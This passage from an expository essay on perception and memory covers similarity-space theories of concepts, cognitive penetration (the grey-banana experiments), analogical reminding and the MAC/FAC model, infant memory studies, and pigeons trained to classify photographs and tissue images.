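Some theorists accept that we perceive things in a similarity space but think concepts belong to the same space. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors holds that a concept is a region of this space. He thinks the most natural concepts are *convex* regions, so anything between two members is also a member, as any shade between two greens is green. If this is right, a mark that falls in the region for birds already classifies what the person sees as a bird.

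Gauker objects that a region can't be a concept. Suppose someone sees an ostrich for the first time and doesn't recognise it as a bird, so its mark falls outside the region. Then somebody explains that ostriches are birds. The region has to grow to include the ostrich, and if the concept *bird* is the region, the person now has a different concept. But the person learned that the *same* concept applies to an animal they hadn't applied it to before.

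Gärdenfors could reply that a concept can change and still be the same concept, just as a club remains the same club when it admits a new member. But then something other than the region must make it the same concept. The ostrich is also a problem for convexity, since an animal could look like something between a sparrow and an ostrich without being a bird. Hernández Conde, in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, thinks the theory should not require convexity. Dropping the requirement would let the region take a more complicated shape, but it wouldn't answer Gauker's objection. Gauker (2007) also argued, in *A critique of the similarity space theory of concepts*, that regions can't be components of judgements, which is the main function of concepts.

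Matthen, who rejects Gauker's view that perception contains no concepts, asks why we could not at least count regions of colour space as *sensory concepts*, since the word "green" corresponds quite closely to one such region. But the boundary a theorist draws around the greens must also make a difference to the perceiver, as it would if the perceiver treated everything inside it alike for some purpose. In Green's magnet model of infants' colour vision, shades move towards typical blues and greens, yet no part of the model stands for green in general.

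In *Patterns of Perception*, Gasiunas (2019) holds that placing something among other possible colours or shapes classifies it without using a concept. A concept groups things by leaving out the differences between them, whereas this placement preserves those differences. If we accept this, we can agree with Matthen that perception classifies things and with Gauker that it doesn't use concepts to do so.

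### Alike in what respect?

In 1972 the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that likeness explains very little. Any two things are alike in some respects and unlike in others, so calling them alike is uninformative until we specify the respect. But if we specify that they are alike in both being red, we have said only that both are red, and the word "alike" adds nothing.

This is a serious problem for Gauker. The duck-rabbit consists of a few flat black lines, so in most respects it is much more like a drawing of a house than like a duck. It resembles a duck only if outline counts for much more than size, colour and flatness. If selecting the outline requires a concept, Gauker will have to readmit the concepts he excluded from perception.

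Coudray (2024), in *As High as Eyes Can See*, answers both parts of the objection. Likeness is not just a matter of sharing properties, because red is more like orange than like blue even though no two of them are the same colour. Coudray also borrows a point from Gauker's 2011 book, that we need only say whether one thing is more like a second thing than like a third, not how alike two things are overall.

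Which of two things an object seems more like still depends on the respect in which they are compared. Suppose a red ball differs from a red brick by 1 unit in colour and 4 in shape, and from a green apple by 4 in colour and 1 in shape. The ball is then √17, or about 4.1, units from each. If differences in colour count double, the ball is 4.5 units from the brick and 8.1 from the apple, so it seems more like the brick. Doubling the differences in shape instead reverses these distances, so the ball seems more like the apple.

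Coudray argues that the visual system can give some dimensions more weight than others without using concepts. When people look at four coloured shapes and attend to colour, those with similar colours seem to form pairs. When they attend to shape, different pairs stand out. They see these groups without having to work them out. Much of this weighting happens automatically, as when the visual system combines local edges into an overall shape. The result then activates stored perceptions that are similar in the selected respects, often without the person consciously remembering anything.

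People can match what they see to a memory without being able to classify it. We often find a face familiar without knowing whose it is. Coudray also cites patients with brain damage whom Daniel Tranel and Antonio Damasio described in 1988. These patients couldn't identify faces they knew, but their skin still responded differently to familiar and unfamiliar faces. However, they had once been able to identify faces, so their earlier concepts might have helped to form the memories.

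Faces also suggest that one space for overall likeness is not enough. Matthen points out that we recognise people despite new spectacles, scars or beards, and that two faces can be alike as faces but unlike as shapes. He thinks perception uses separate spaces for faces, voices and other important things, each with its own weights. If so, the visual system has to treat something as a face before it can compare it using the right weights. Treating something as a face looks like applying one of Block's nonconceptual categories. That would answer Goodman without concepts, but it would also mean that Gauker is wrong to exclude categories from perception altogether.

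In adults, the weights are unlikely to be fixed. Victor and Conte (2025), in *Task-dependent modulation of similarity judgments*, note that the distances in a perceptual space can change with the task. *Nameability affects subjective and objective measures of visual similarity* reports that people were more likely to group two shapes together if the shapes shared a name, although earlier tests had found all the shapes equally far apart. The names may have affected perception, and not just how people decided to group the shapes, because in the same experiments shapes that were easier to name were also easier to tell apart from other images.

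### The grey banana

Even if names and concepts can change how things look, that doesn't prove Gauker's opponents right, because a concept may cause a change in an experience without being part of it. The usual example is a grey banana. In 2006 Thorsten Hansen and colleagues asked people to adjust the colours of pictures of fruit until each looked grey. People made the banana slightly blue, as if to cancel out yellow that was not there. A picture of a banana that really was grey apparently looked a little yellow to them.

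John Delk and Samuel Fillenbaum got a similar result in 1965. They cut shapes out of the same orange paper and asked people to adjust the colour of a background until it matched each shape. People chose a redder background for hearts and lips than for shapes of things that are not usually red.

Philosophers speak of *cognitive penetration* when a person's beliefs, desires or concepts change how a thing looks to them, although the thing, the viewing conditions and the state of their eyes stay the same. Many also require the person's attention to stay the same. Macpherson argues in *Cognitive Penetration of Colour Experience* that beliefs about an object's typical colour can have this effect, and that the usual alternative explanations don't work for these cases.

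Macpherson (2015), in *Cognitive Penetration and Nonconceptual Content*, asks whether such an experience could still be nonconceptual. In her "classic" model of penetration, a belief produces an experience that nobody could have without the relevant concept. In her "lite" model, the belief produces an experience that people could also have without the belief's influence. The banana fits the lite model. If someone's beliefs make a grey banana look pale yellow, it may look just as a pale yellow banana would look to a child with no concept of yellow. On the state view, the experience is therefore nonconceptual, even if concepts caused it on this occasion.

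Macpherson proposes that beliefs affect perception by producing mental imagery, which then merges with what the person sees. In 1910 Cheves Perky asked people to imagine objects while looking at a wall onto which she secretly projected faint pictures. They said they were only imagining the objects, but what they imagined resembled the pictures. In a later version, people who were asked to imagine the New York skyline while a picture of a tomato appeared on the wall reported imagining the skyline at sunset.

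Tye had already explained ambiguous figures in a similar way. He holds that concepts can influence how the visual system divides a figure into parts, but that once the figure is divided, its look is fixed, whatever concepts the viewer has. Hearing the word "duck" may therefore help someone find the duck sooner, but a person with no concept of a duck could have had the same experience. Gauker could say much the same about the position of a mark.

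The philosopher Athanassios Raftopoulos instead defines nonconceptual content as the content of early vision, roughly the first 120 milliseconds of visual processing, which he believes thought can't directly influence. On his definition, if concepts directly affect how an experience is produced, its content is not purely nonconceptual.

Toribio, in *Nonconceptualism and the Cognitive Impenetrability of Early Vision*, objects that this confuses what causes an experience with what a person needs in order to have it. A viewer might see the duck-rabbit as a rabbit because they used the concept *rabbit*, although they could have had the same experience without it. Raftopoulos replies that the concept only directs the viewer's attention and does not affect early vision itself. Toribio answers that whether a concept acts directly or through attention has no bearing on whether the viewer *needs*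 it. A person might also need a concept to have an experience that can justify a belief, even if the concept did not affect how the visual system produced the experience.

Raftopoulos also rejects Macpherson's account of penetration lite. In *Cognitive Penetration Lite and Nonconceptual Content* (2016), he argues that a state with conceptual content and one with nonconceptual content can't have the same content or feel the same. If that is true, the grey banana can't look exactly the way a pale yellow one looks to the child. But someone who thinks the concept is only a cause of the experience will see no reason to suppose the two experiences differ in content or feel.

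The colour effect may not be real. *Problems for the Purported Cognitive Penetration of Perceptual Color Experience* (Gross, Chaisilprungraung and Kaplan 2014) questions both the evidence for it and the mechanism Macpherson proposes. In 2019 J. J. Valenti and Chaz Firestone tested the effect by asking people to find the odd colour among three objects, such as a grey disc, a grey banana and a slightly blue banana. If the blue banana looks grey and the grey one looks yellow, the grey banana should be the odd one out, but people picked the blue one. This suggests that people in the earlier experiments saw the colours correctly and that their knowledge of bananas affected only how they made the adjustments.

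If a grey banana does look yellow, the visual system itself may be linking a familiar shape with its usual colour, as Block suggested about infants and the colours of faces. In Gauker's terms, most of the marks that bananas have left are at yellow, and a new mark with the same shape might shift towards them. The banana would then look yellow because it resembles earlier bananas, and the viewer would need neither a belief about bananas nor a concept of them.

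## How garbage cans can remind someone of Stonehenge

If Gauker is right, the bananas people have seen can make a new one look yellow without coming to mind, but at other times people do recall the earlier thing. In *Analogy and Conceptual Change*, Dietrich (2000) imagines someone walking down a street at night who sees a jumble of garbage cans, some upright and some lying on their sides or against each other, and suddenly thinks of Stonehenge. This is a case of *reminding*, in which something a person perceives or thinks brings back a memory without a deliberate search.

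Classical Indian philosophers discussed a simpler case, in which seeing a cow brings back the word "cow". Somebody had to teach that word, but the walker connects garbage cans with Stonehenge without being taught to. The likeness between them seems to be enough. It is less clear whether the walker first has to classify what is in the street, and under which concepts.

### Three kinds of likeness

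Dietrich distinguishes two processes in cases like this. *Retrieval* brings an item from long-term memory into working memory, where it joins the perception that prompted it. *Mapping* then finds which parts of the memory and the perception correspond. Here, the cans correspond to the stones, and one can leaning on another corresponds to one stone leaning on another.

Following the psychologist Dedre Gentner, he also distinguishes three kinds of reminding. In a *literal* reminding, the two things share both their properties and the relations among their parts, as when garbage cans remind someone of other garbage cans. In a *superficial* one, they share only properties, as when a yellow balloon reminds someone of the sun. In an *analogical* one, they share relations but few properties. For example, a colleague skiing with Dietrich took off a glove to cool down and said her hand was like a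 panting dog's tongue. Both were giving off heat, though a hand doesn't look much like a tongue.

Dietrich counts the case as an analogy because the garbage cans share relations with the stones of Stonehenge, such as leaning and lying next to one another. He admits that Gentner might call the case superficial.

### Stories about a hawk

In *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993) tested which kinds of similarity bring back a memory. In one of their stories, a hawk called Karla sees a hunter whose arrows have no feathers. He shoots at her and misses, she gives him some of her feathers, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. About a week after reading this and 31 other stories, students read new ones and wrote down any old story that came to mind.

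Some of the new stories had similar characters but a different plot. In one, an eagle gives a sportsman feathers in return for a promise not to attack eagles, but he kills her with a bolt fitted with the feathers. Others had the same plot but different characters. In one, a country survives a badly aimed attack, offers to sell its neighbour the computers it wanted, and receives a promise of peace. All the new stories contained events like those in the originals, such as attacks and promises.

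In the first experiment, 30 students recalled the original for 78 per cent of the stories with similar characters, 44 per cent of those with the same plot, and 25 per cent of those that shared only events. The second experiment tested 36 students and added stories that matched the originals in both characters and plot. Other students rated each pair of stories from 1 to 5 for similarity and for "soundness", meaning how well a reader could predict one story from the other.

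| What the new story shared, besides events | Recalled the original | Similarity | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters and plot | 56% | 4.50 | 4.41 |
| Characters only | 53% | 3.40 | 2.70 |
| Plot only | 12% | 4.09 | 4.16 |
| Neither | 9% | 2.88 | 2.58 |

The order of the recall rates is more trustworthy than the exact figures, since recall for stories that shared the plot fell from 44 to 12 per cent between the two experiments. Students rated these stories as more similar to the originals than stories that shared characters, but the stories with shared plots reminded them of the originals much less often. Gauker admitted that different ways of measuring similarity might give different similarity spaces, and something like this seems to have happened here. Stories are not perceptions, but people apparently use a different kind of similarity to compare two stories in front of them than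 the kind that brings a story to mind.

Gentner and her colleagues also tested whether the students had forgotten the plots. They asked other students to choose which of two new stories better matched one they had read a week earlier. When both new stories had characters like those in the original, the students chose the one with the right plot 82 per cent of the time, so they had stored the plot. When neither did, they chose it 55 per cent of the time, which is about chance. Without similar characters, the students seemed unable to use the plot to retrieve the memory.

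Structure can still affect retrieval. In *Retrieval Competition in Memory for Analogies*, people recalled related passages significantly more often when the cue also matched the passages' structure. In *Reviving inert knowledge*, Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) accept that surface features such as characters and settings drive most remindings of past situations. But they report that people retrieve past events by structure more easily after abstracting a common structure from analogies.

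### Many are called but few are chosen

Why would memory favour matches that people themselves consider poor? Forbus, Gentner and Law (1994), in *MAC/FAC*, suggest that it saves effort. Comparing the structure of two stories is slow, and nobody could do it for every memory each time something happened. They therefore propose a cheap first stage that picks out a few candidates and a costly second stage that compares these properly. The name of their computer model stands for "many are called but few are chosen". It works as follows:

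1. Every memory comes with a list that records how often each predicate, such as "hunter", "leans on" or "causes", occurs in its description. The model makes a similar list for the cue.
2. It multiplies each number in the cue's list by the corresponding number in a memory's list and adds up the results. This sum, the *dot product*, is that memory's score.
3. It passes on the memory with the highest score and any others within 10 per cent of it.
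4. For each of these, it pairs statements in the cue with statements in the memory that use the same predicate, and then pairs the things those statements are about.
5. It combines the pairs into the largest consistent match it can find. One thing can't correspond to two, and if two statements correspond, the things they are about must correspond too.
6. It scores each match, giving extra credit for connected systems such as chains of causes, and returns the best match and any within 10 per cent of it.

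Suppose the description of a cue uses "beside" three times, "leans on" once and "stone" not at all, so its list is (3,1,0). A memory of a row of standing stones has the list (3,0,1), and a memory of a collapsed wall has the list (1,1,3). The row scores 3×3 + 1×0 + 0×1 = 9, and the wall scores 3×1 + 1×1 + 0×3 = 4. The actual model first divides each list by its length, so that a long description doesn't score higher merely because it contains more words. The scores become 0.90 and about 0.38. Only the row of stones reaches the second stage.

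The first stage doesn't represent who did what to whom, so "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" produce the same list. Only the second stage can distinguish them. It can also transfer information from the memory to the cue. When the model compares an atom with the solar system, it pairs the nucleus with the sun and the electrons with the planets, and may then generate the hypothesis that an attractive force makes the electrons revolve.

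Forbus and colleagues tested the model by encoding nine sets of the hawk stories and their variants. With 36 variants in memory and an original story as the cue, it retrieved on average 0.78 stories that matched in characters and plot, 0.44 that matched in characters, 0.22 that matched in plot, and none that shared only events. The students' recall followed the same order. The second stage would usually rank a story with a matching plot above one with matching characters, but the first stage seldom passes on a story that matches in plot but not in characters.

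The model has clear limitations. Even in a larger test, its memory held only about 125 fables and plays, which other researchers had already encoded. It also almost always retrieves something, whereas people often see things that remind them of nothing. The model's memories also don't compete, but in *Retrieval Competition in Memory for Analogies*, people found it harder to retrieve a passage if their memory also contained a related one.

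### Where the concepts come in

The first stage of recall needs concepts, even though it only compares lists of numbers and ignores how the concepts fit together. The numbers count predicates in a description that already has a structure, and Forbus and colleagues assume that such descriptions are "canonical conceptual representations". In their encoding of the hawk story, Karla is a hawk, Mani is a hunter, and Karla *realizes* that Mani *desires* feathers. The model can reuse each of these predicates in descriptions of other characters, much as Evans required of concepts.

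Forbus and colleagues also tried counting only properties, such as being black or being a hunter, in the lists. None of the 121 combinations of cutoffs they tried for the two stages reproduced the human results. Counting only relations reproduced them with some combinations, but then the first stage had to pass on about half of everything in memory. In this model, then, even the first stage, which takes little computation, has to use counts of both relations and properties.

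The model assumes this, but the walker's mind need not work that way. One can calculate a dot product from any two lists of numbers, including measurements of brightness, outline and tilt. A first stage that worked on such measurements could find memories that looked like the cue without counting any predicates. It would resemble Gauker's similarity space, or Coudray's account of how a selected outline activates stored perceptions. But Forbus and colleagues did not test such a model, and their data come from adults who had read and understood stories.

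Whether a reminding needs concepts probably depends on what the two things have in common. Wharton, Holyoak and Lange (1996) distinguish several levels of similarity between stories. Trying out for a band is like being interviewed for a job because the people have similar roles and do similar things. The fable of the sour grapes is like an anecdote about a disgruntled job seeker because the goals and plans correspond and the plans fail in similar ways. Someone probably couldn't be reminded of the fable in this way without understanding what it is to want something and fail to get it.

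The skier's remark also seems to need a concept, perhaps that of cooling down. The garbage cans are a better candidate for a case where someone is reminded of something without using concepts. If Peacocke is right that a child can see that a shape is symmetrical without having the concept of symmetry, the walker may be able to see that one garbage can is leaning on another without using the concept of leaning. Seeing a rough arrangement of upright and fallen shapes might then be enough to bring Stonehenge to mind. But the walker has the concept of leaning and may well be using it, so the example can't settle whether reminding requires concepts.

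### Whether retrieval changes the memory

MAC/FAC compares descriptions that were alike before the reminding. Dietrich thinks this gets the order wrong in analogical cases. On his *analogical conceptual change hypothesis*, retrieval itself changes the structure of the cue, the memory or both, and this change produces the analogy. He doesn't assume that every item in memory is a concept, so the hypothesis could also apply to a perception of the cans.

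Dietrich argues mainly from probability. The cans almost certainly haven't fallen in the same pattern as the stones, and are unlikely to match even a faded, partial memory of that pattern. But according to Gentner's theory, two things are analogous only if their relational structures are identical at some level. Dietrich infers that the walker's representations didn't match before the reminding but did afterwards, so the reminding must have changed at least one of them. He adds that people can see analogies between all kinds of things, and are unlikely to have stored all these ways of matching in advance.

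One could object that the two patterns only need to be *similar* beforehand. Dietrich answers that things are similar only if something about them is identical. Two strings of letters may be alike because they share some letters, have nine letters each, or both use the English alphabet. He can't imagine two strings being alike without sharing any feature. Without some identity, he thinks, one would have to explain each similarity by a further similarity, endlessly.

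This answer works for strings of letters but not for colours, as Coudray's comparison of red with orange and blue showed. It also fails for angles, since a tilt of 40 degrees is closer to one of 45 than to one of 90. These similarities are matters of distance, so they don't require identical parts or lead to a regress. If memory can use distances like these, the fallen cans could remind someone of the fallen stones without matching them exactly.

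MAC/FAC can also avoid the conclusion, because its second stage looks for the largest consistent match between parts of two descriptions and doesn't require the whole arrangements to correspond. In reply to a similar suggestion, Dietrich argues that a partial match may start the process but doesn't explain where the fully matching structure comes from. But if both descriptions already include one tall thing leaning on another, the walker can notice what they share without building new structure. Whether the low-probability argument succeeds therefore depends on how abstractly people store arrangements, and Dietrich has no independent evidence about that.

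Dietrich also raises what he calls the paradox of analogy. Suppose that mapping the cans onto the stones means activating the memory of the stones, and that activation spreads from one part of a memory to the next. The walker should then retrieve everything they remember about Stonehenge, including that it is made of stone, and not just the part that fits the cans. If retrieval worked this way, there would be no analogies.

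He considers two solutions. The simpler one is that mapping alters structures without activating them, but this leaves activation unexplained. He prefers the bolder solution that nothing in memory is permanently a property or a relation. A person may represent an apple simply as red at one moment, and at another as standing in the relation *colour of* to red. During an analogical reminding, properties could turn into relations, leaving no separate properties for activation to spread to.

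The paradox may not need such a drastic solution. Dietrich himself points out that thinking about cats doesn't activate everything a person knows about cats either. Something must limit how far activation spreads in ordinary thinking, and the same limit might apply to analogies.

Dietrich says that he doesn't know how to test the hypothesis experimentally. One difficulty is telling when the change happened. If walkers drew the cans from memory afterwards and made them look too much like Stonehenge, this would show that the reminding had affected their memory of the cans. But the change might have happened during retrieval, as Dietrich thinks, or a moment later, while they were comparing the cans with Stonehenge. He concedes that mapping might make the change, and insists only that it happens at some point during the reminding.

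### How much of the past is in storage

MAC/FAC and Dietrich's theory both assume that a cue retrieves something stored in the brain. Robbins (2017), in *Analogical reminding and the storage of experience*, questions this assumption by developing a paradox from Douglas Hofstadter and Emmanuel Sander's *Surfaces and Essences* (2013). Almost any detail of a past event can one day remind someone of something else, so people's experience must apparently remain available in full detail. But Hofstadter and Sander see no way for the brain to store so much or to find the right detail when needed.

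Robbins thinks the problem is worse than they realised. Following the psychologist J. J. Gibson, he holds that an event consists of patterns that stay constant through a changing flow of sights, sounds and touches. These patterns exist only over time, so he finds it hard to imagine how a static memory could hold them. He looks for a solution in the work of the French philosopher Henri Bergson. *Is Experience Stored in the Brain?* (Robbins, 2020) takes up Bergson's view that philosophers of consciousness should not simply assume that experience is stored there.

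The argument depends on experience remaining available in full, and ordinary memory gives some reason to doubt that it does. *Reuniting Memory and Reasoning Research* cites a 1979 study in which Nickerson and Adams tested Americans' memory of the penny. On average, 61 per cent left out any given element, and 90 per cent left out the word "Liberty". But people may store more than they can recall on request. Gentner's students chose the right plot in a direct comparison, even though stories with that plot rarely reminded them of the original.

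The premise is more doubtful because few remindings need so much detail. To think of Stonehenge, the walker needs only a rough memory of some large stones, a few of them fallen. Many different details can each prompt a reminding, but this doesn't show that a person has kept them all, since people don't notice the remindings they fail to have.

### Links, images and inferences

Suppose that the brain does store something the cans can activate. We can then ask what kind of step leads from the cans to Stonehenge. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Non-Inferential Transitions*, distinguish inference from other ways of getting from one mental state to another. Someone who thinks that it is raining, and that the game is off if it rains, can infer that the game is off. On their account, a step is an inference if it meets three conditions:

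1. Both states have separable parts, like sentences.
2. The mind has a built-in rule that applies to them because of how those parts fit together.
3. Nothing else intervenes to cause the step.

The rule applies whatever the subject matter. For example, it leads from the thoughts that an apple is wax and that it is inedible if it is wax to the conclusion that the apple is inedible.

An *associative transition* happens because two representations are linked, not because one supports the other. In Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's example, a person who sees pictures of Donald Trump and Rosa Luxemburg side by side two hundred times will start to think of one when they think of the other. Knowing that the two have almost nothing to do with each other won't break the link. Only further conditioning, such as seeing each picture many times without the other, will weaken it. An association is also not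 a claim about the things it links, so someone can think of sugar and then of sweetness without thinking that sugar is sweet.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that the link itself works equally well in both directions. "Ulterior" brings "motive" to mind more readily than "motive" brings "ulterior", but they suggest this is because people also store the phrase "ulterior motive", and the first word activates that phrase more easily than the second does.

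Steps between mental images belong in neither group. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler found that the further one object is turned from another, the longer people take to see that the two have the same shape, as though they were rotating one in their minds. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that this happens because the same part of an image shows both shape and orientation, so the mind can't take out the shape and compare it. It has to pass through the orientations in between. Unlike logical rules, the rules for such steps concern particular shapes and angles, so Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum don't count the steps as inferences, however complicated the computation.

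When garbage cans first remind someone of Stonehenge, the person isn't making an inference, because the cans imply nothing about Stonehenge. The reminding doesn't quite fit Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's description of association either, because the person hadn't already linked the two. It may create a link, so that a later visit to Stonehenge reminds the person of the cans.

The first reminding is perhaps closest to the process described by some theories they mention in passing, in which people recognise an object by matching its image against stored views. In those theories the match leads to a category, but it could equally lead to the memory of a particular place. If the perception and the memory are both like pictures, this step need not involve any concept. MAC/FAC, by contrast, compares descriptions that are more like sentences. To choose between these accounts of the garbage cans,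 psychologists would need to study what scenes bring to mind, as well as what stories do.

### A reason or only a cause

The sight of the cans causes the walker to think of Stonehenge, but it gives the walker no reason to believe anything about the place. Even when a reminding seems to provide a reason, it only draws attention to the facts that do. Suppose that a bicycle reminds a woman of one whose brakes failed, and she decides to check its brakes before riding it. She has a reason to check them if the two bicycles are the same make, but not if they are merely the same colour, though the reminding may happen in exactly the same way in both cases. Her reason comes from the earlier failure together with a relevant likeness between the bicycles.

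Retrieval itself does not seem to respond to reasons. Forbus and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schumacher and Gentner gave people proverbs to read and later showed them new ones. They told some participants to write down as many proverbs with a similar underlying structure as possible, and only those. These participants wrote down far fewer superficial matches than the others did, but no more structural ones. They could reject poor matches that came to mind but couldn't make themselves think of better ones. Similarly, the students who read the hawk stories rated as unsound the matches that had come to mind most easily.

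Even a good analogy provides only a limited sort of reason. Comparing an atom to the solar system correctly suggests that a force attracts electrons to the nucleus, but it may also suggest, wrongly, that the force is gravity. Forbus and colleagues call such results conjectures, which people must test by other means. An analogy can still be a good reason to try something. In experiments by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak in the early 1980s, people had to find a way to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the surrounding flesh. Only about 10 per cent usually think of aiming several weak rays at it from different directions. About 30 per cent did so after reading a story in which soldiers converge on a fort, and about 75 per cent did when also given a hint that the story might help. Most people had remembered the story but did not think of it until someone prompted them.

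McDowell would presumably say that a memory gives people a reason only if they can ask whether the likeness is relevant, which requires concepts. Burge's notion of entitlement has weaker requirements. Things that look alike often behave alike, so remindings based on appearance may be a fairly reliable guide to what will happen next. A dog that sees a tree trunk, remembers a squirrel on a similar one and expects another might then be entitled to its expectation, although it can't examine why. But Burge bases entitlement on what perceptual states represent when they work normally. To extend it to the dog's expectation, one would have to show that memory also has the function of indicating what is likely to happen, and does not merely bring back whatever looks similar.

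## Learning from likeness in babies, pigeons and people who know the rule

David Hume thought that people and animals expect the future to resemble the past because of custom, not argument. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he mentions a horse that has learned how high it can jump and a dog that has been whipped before and now fears pain when someone lifts a whip. Hume denied that animals form such expectations by reasoning that similar causes have similar effects. He said the same of children, and of most adults most of the time. A child who has burned a finger on one candle avoids other candles because they look similar. Hume asks anyone who claims that the child has an argument for this to produce it, and he won't accept one that is too difficult for a small child.

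But a creature might use concepts without constructing an argument. The child could first classify the new flame as a candle and then draw back out of habit. To find out how much likeness alone affects behavior, psychologists have varied how closely a new thing resembles an old one and recorded how babies, animals and adults respond.

### A kick that babies forget and recover

The psychologist Carolyn Rovee-Collier taught babies of about three months to move a mobile by kicking. Rovee-Collier, Borza and colleagues (1993) describe the method in *Infants' eyewitness testimony*. A baby lies under a mobile with a ribbon around one ankle. For three minutes the other end of the ribbon hangs from an empty stand, while an observer counts the baby's kicks. The experimenter then moves the ribbon to the stand that holds the mobile, and for nine minutes each kick shakes the mobile. Most babies soon kick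 much more. After a second session the next day, the experimenter waits, hangs up a mobile again and ties the ribbon to the empty stand. Kicking no longer moves the mobile, so a baby that kicks more than it did at the start must be drawing on memory.

At first this memory is very specific. In *Substituting new details for old?*, Rovee-Collier, Adler and Borza (1994) tested some babies one day after training. Those who saw the same mobile kicked at 94 per cent of their rate at the end of training. Those who saw a different mobile kicked at 53 per cent, which was not reliably more than before training. Three days after training, other babies kicked at 94 per cent for the old mobile and 86 per cent for a new one, and the difference was not significant. After six or seven days without practice, babies of this age stop responding to either.

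But the memory is still there. In *Reactivation of infant memory* (1980), Rovee-Collier and her colleagues reminded some babies by letting them watch the mobile move for a few minutes without being able to control it. A day later these babies kicked as though they had forgotten nothing, even if two or four weeks had passed since training. The longer ago a baby forgot, the longer the reminder has to last. In *Minimum Duration of Reactivation at 3 Months of Age*, 7.5 seconds was enough one day after forgetting, but babies needed 180 seconds after three weeks.

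Rovee-Collier (1999) describes an experiment that makes it unlikely that the reminder itself teaches or excites the baby. Babies trained at eight weeks, who normally forget within a day or two, received a reminder every three weeks. They still remembered four and a half months after training, and most still did after five and a quarter. Babies who saw the same reminders without the training showed no sign of remembering anything.

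The reminder has to closely resemble the original mobile. Two weeks or more after training, a new mobile has no effect, and neither does the old one if it contains more than one new object. *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development* reports that in tests soon after training, replacing between one and three of a mobile's five parts could be enough to stop young infants from responding. But infants can ignore some differences. When Rovee-Collier's team trained babies with blocks that showed the letter A in a different colour each day, the babies also kicked at an A in a new colour, but not at a 2 in that same colour.

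Some detail of the mobile must have survived in the baby's memory, even though it no longer controlled the baby's kicking on the third day, because weeks later only a near copy of the mobile works as a reminder. If the memory had blurred so much that any mobile resembled it closely enough to start the baby kicking, a wide range of reminders should work too.

Three-month-olds trained to kick at one mobile don't kick at a different one the next day. If they used the concept *mobile* to decide when to kick, they presumably would. This suggests that the look of the particular mobile brings back the response. Infants of nine and twelve months who learn to press a lever that moves a toy train, however, will press it for a new train up to two weeks later. Rovee-Collier thinks that they notice the difference and disregard it, as if to test whether the new train works like the old one. This is closer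 to classifying things by what they do.

However, the way the babies recover a memory differs from suddenly thinking of Stonehenge. At three months the memory takes at least eight hours to return after the reminder, and it doesn't return at once until about twelve months. The experiment shows that seeing something similar can restore what a baby has learned to do, but it doesn't show that the baby consciously recalls the earlier sessions.

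Things other than likeness also matter. If an experimenter made a new mobile move in front of the babies for three minutes just after training, they kicked at it the next day as if they had trained with it. They did not do this if the new mobile had hung still for the three minutes. The babies had apparently linked the two mobiles, which looked quite different, because both moved at about the same time.

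### What the hippocampus does when a baby sees a picture once

The mobile experiments require two long training sessions, but a person may remember something they saw only once. Tristan Yates, Nick Turk-Browne and colleagues looked for memories of this kind in *Hippocampal encoding of memories in human infants* (2025). They scanned the brains of 26 infants, aged four months to two years, who lay awake looking at pictures of faces, objects and scenes. About a minute after an infant first saw a picture, the researchers showed it again beside a new one of the same type. According to Turk-Browne's account in Scientific American, *You don’t remember being a baby, but your brain was making memories*, they counted a picture as remembered if the infant looked at it longer than at the new one.

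The hippocampus, a part of the brain adults need to remember events, was more active when infants first saw the pictures they later seemed to remember. ScienceAlert reports that this was true of 11 of the 13 infants over a year old, but not of the younger ones.

Counting a longer look at the familiar picture as a sign of memory may seem odd, because the experiments on infants' colour categories counted a longer look at the *new* colour. Infants who remember a picture can show either preference, so some of the pictures scored as forgotten may have left a memory too. The link between the scores and hippocampal activity a minute earlier gives the scoring some support, since a meaningless score would be unlikely to show such a link. But in *Episodic-like memory in infancy*, an article for the International Congress of Infant Studies, Yates notes that psychologists have traditionally taken a preference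 for the familiar picture to mean that an infant stored it only partly.

Infants can therefore store something about a particular picture after one brief look, at least from about their first birthday. The study doesn't show whether they classified the picture as they stored it. It also doesn't explain how three-month-olds remember a mobile, because the effect was not reliable at that age. Yates cites earlier work in which the hippocampus was involved in learning regular patterns in infants as young as three months. That kind of learning may come first and give infants a background against which single events stand out.

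### Pigeons that sort photographs

A pigeon can live in a laboratory for years and complete thousands of trials, so researchers can control what it has seen far better than they can with a baby. In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland taught pigeons to peck a key for food only when a photograph had people in it. The people differed in number, position and dress, so the pigeons could not rely on a single patch of colour or a simple outline. Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) extended the method to trees, bodies of water and one particular woman.

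These experiments depend on how the birds respond to new photographs. A pigeon can remember more than 1,800 pictures, so it might learn the right response to each training picture without noticing anything the pictures have in common. Herrnstein's pigeons also responded correctly to pictures they had never seen, so memory of single pictures can't be the whole explanation.

In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer*, Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) used pictures that no pigeon could have seen before. Each bird saw a magnified slice of human breast tissue on a touchscreen, pecked it several times, and then pecked a blue or a yellow bar. One colour was correct for benign tissue and the other for cancer, and a correct choice brought a food pellet. Four birds began with 12 pictures of each kind and went from 50 per cent correct, which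 is chance, to 85 per cent in 15 days. The researchers then mixed in new pictures and gave food for either answer to these, so that the test would not teach the birds which answer was right. On the first day of testing, the pigeons scored 87 per cent on familiar pictures and 85 per cent on new ones.

The cancer pictures tended to be darker, so the birds might have been sorting them by brightness. Levenson and colleagues therefore trained four other pigeons on pictures in a single hue, with matched brightness and contrast. These pigeons learned the training pictures well and still did better than chance on new ones, though not as well as the birds that had seen colour. So they were using some pattern in the tissue, but colour or brightness had helped the first group classify new pictures.

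The results were very different in a third task, where four pigeons had to tell benign from malignant lumps in X-ray images. This is hard even for radiologists. After 80 days, two were right about 80 per cent of the time and two about 60 per cent. On new images, the birds averaged 50 per cent on the first day and 44 per cent over the next four days. They had memorised the training images and learned nothing that applied to others, although the two better birds' training scores alone would have suggested that they were learning to diagnose cancer.

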